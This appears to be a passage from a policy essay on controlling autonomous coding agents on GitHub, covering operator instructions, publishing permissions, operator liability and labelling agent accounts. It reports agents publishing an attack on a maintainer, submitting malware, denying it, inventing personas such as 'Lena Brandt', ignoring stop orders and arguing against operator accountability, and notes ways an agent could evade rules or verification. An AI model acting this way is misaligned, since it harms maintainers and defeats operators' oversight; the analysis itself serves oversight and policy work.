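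A written instruction would probably have prevented the research and the reply, if the operator had meant it. MJ Rathbun's file included an instruction not to be an asshole, which left the agent to decide whether its post broke that rule. "End the task when a maintainer closes the pull request" would have left it much less to decide. Still, that instruction would have conflicted with "Don't stand down", and Mythos 5 sometimes kept attacking even after an order in capitals to stop.

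Publishing can do lasting damage, so agents should not have permission to publish on their own either. The operator could have owned the blog's repository and required their own approval for each post, through the review feature maintainers use for code. They would also have had to stop the agent from publishing in other repositories, since it did all its posting through GitHub's command-line program.

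Neither measure helps if the operator wants the attack, and approval may not help much if the operator is careless. An operator who answers questions with "you respond, dont ask me" might well approve a thousand-word post without reading it.

The Mythos 5 sequence shows a gap in the table, which covers how an agent behaves during review but not what its code does. The agent's pull request contained malware from the start. The emails under invented names clearly break the rules. Demir then warned publicly, but he wasn't a maintainer, so the pull request stayed open and the first row would have let the agent keep answering questions. Only the freeze after an accusation would have required the agent to stop before it denied the malware, replaced the code and brought in "Lena Brandt".

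A written instruction would have been weak protection here, because the agent was already calling the developers "personas" and could have reasoned that rules about real reviewers didn't apply to them. It needed a network that blocked it from sending email or registering accounts. Anthropic similarly believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

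Permissions can't stop an agent from lying in a comment it is allowed to post. Even with one account and no email, the agent could have said that it had reviewed its change and found it safe. Jia Tan would also have complied with almost every rule in the table. Tan sent useful patches and waited patiently while others complained. If Tan controlled Kumar and Ens, this broke the rule about using one account, but nobody reading the mailing list could have known.

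### Operator liability

Shambaugh wants policy on operator liability, on identifying AI agents and tracing their owners, and on platforms' duty to enforce these rules, but he leaves the details open.

GitHub's terms make the owner of a machine account responsible for the account's actions, and Anthropic expects operators who accept its usage policies to ensure that they use Claude appropriately. These are agreements between a company and its customer. A maintainer can report a violation, but the company decides whether to act. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* argues that Claude's constitution is an alignment tool and not a source of legal liability, so it doesn't help the maintainer either.

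A liability law could require the maintainer to prove negligence, meaning that the operator failed to take reasonable care. This would be fairly easy in the Matplotlib case if the operator's statement is true, since they told the agent not to ask, didn't read the post before publication and let the agent run for six more days. Or the law could impose strict liability, which makes operators liable for whatever their agents do, however careful they were. A court would then not need to decide whether the operator ordered the attack, which Shambaugh still can't establish.

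Strict liability would be harsh on a careful hobbyist if a stranger manipulated their agent, as people tried to do with MJ Rathbun. A reasonable compromise would apply strict liability only to what an agent publishes about a named person, since an operator can remove nearly all of that risk by approving such posts before they are published. For other harm, the law could require proof of negligence.

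An operator can take away an agent's logins or switch it off, as MJ Rathbun's operator apparently did in the end. The agent had posted an argument against holding its operator responsible, wrongly claiming that an operator can do little to an agent beyond adding a note to its prompt, while a boss can discipline or dismiss a subordinate.

A stronger objection to liability is that it would be hard to enforce. Shambaugh didn't know whom to sue, and a volunteer may not have the money or energy for a lawsuit, especially against someone in another country. Liability would therefore mostly influence companies and other operators that people can find.

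A reader of Shambaugh's blog suggested that projects charge AI agents about $100 in bitcoin for each pull request, which would make operators pay without anyone going to court. Another reader wondered whether a determined agent would extort the money from people. A refundable deposit might be fairer than a fee, and the operator could stay anonymous. But an agent that posed as a person would avoid paying, so the cost would fall on operators who were honest about using an agent.

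### Identifying agents

An identification rule could require anything from a public label on automated accounts to the operator's legal name. With only a label, a reviewer would know that an account is automated but not whom to contact when it misbehaves. Publishing operators' legal names would solve that problem, but enforcing the requirement would seriously intrude on human contributors' privacy. Many people contribute under pseudonyms, some because they fear harassment, and an undeclared agent looks like another pseudonymous person, so a platform would have to check everyone to find such agents.

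Platforms could make operators reachable without naming them. GitHub already requires an email address for each account, so it could forward a maintainer's complaint and suspend a machine account if nobody answered within a week. Shambaugh used a similar idea when he asked MJ Rathbun's operator to come forward. He asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique key privately and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts, which would prove control of the account without revealing a name. Neither method would prove that a person was answering, though, since an agent with access to the mailbox could reply or post the key itself.

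It can also be hard to tell which accounts need a label. Readers accused Curtis, who had proposed the approval step, of being an AI agent. A reply under his name said that AI had generated the comment but that the commenter was human. If that is true, labelling his account as automated would be misleading. A label should therefore depend on whether a person approves each public action, not on who wrote the words. A platform can't tell this from the text, so it would have to rely on the operator's word and on signs such as 59 hours of uninterrupted activity.

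Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make several of these constraints optional. An operator can run one at home, where no AI company monitors it, and can retrain it to remove behaviour that the company trained in. Shambaugh objects to relying on the major companies' safeguards for this reason. The main constraints that the operator of such an agent doesn't control are account rules and the law. The agent still needs an account to submit a pull request on GitHub, and its operator would still be liable for what it published.
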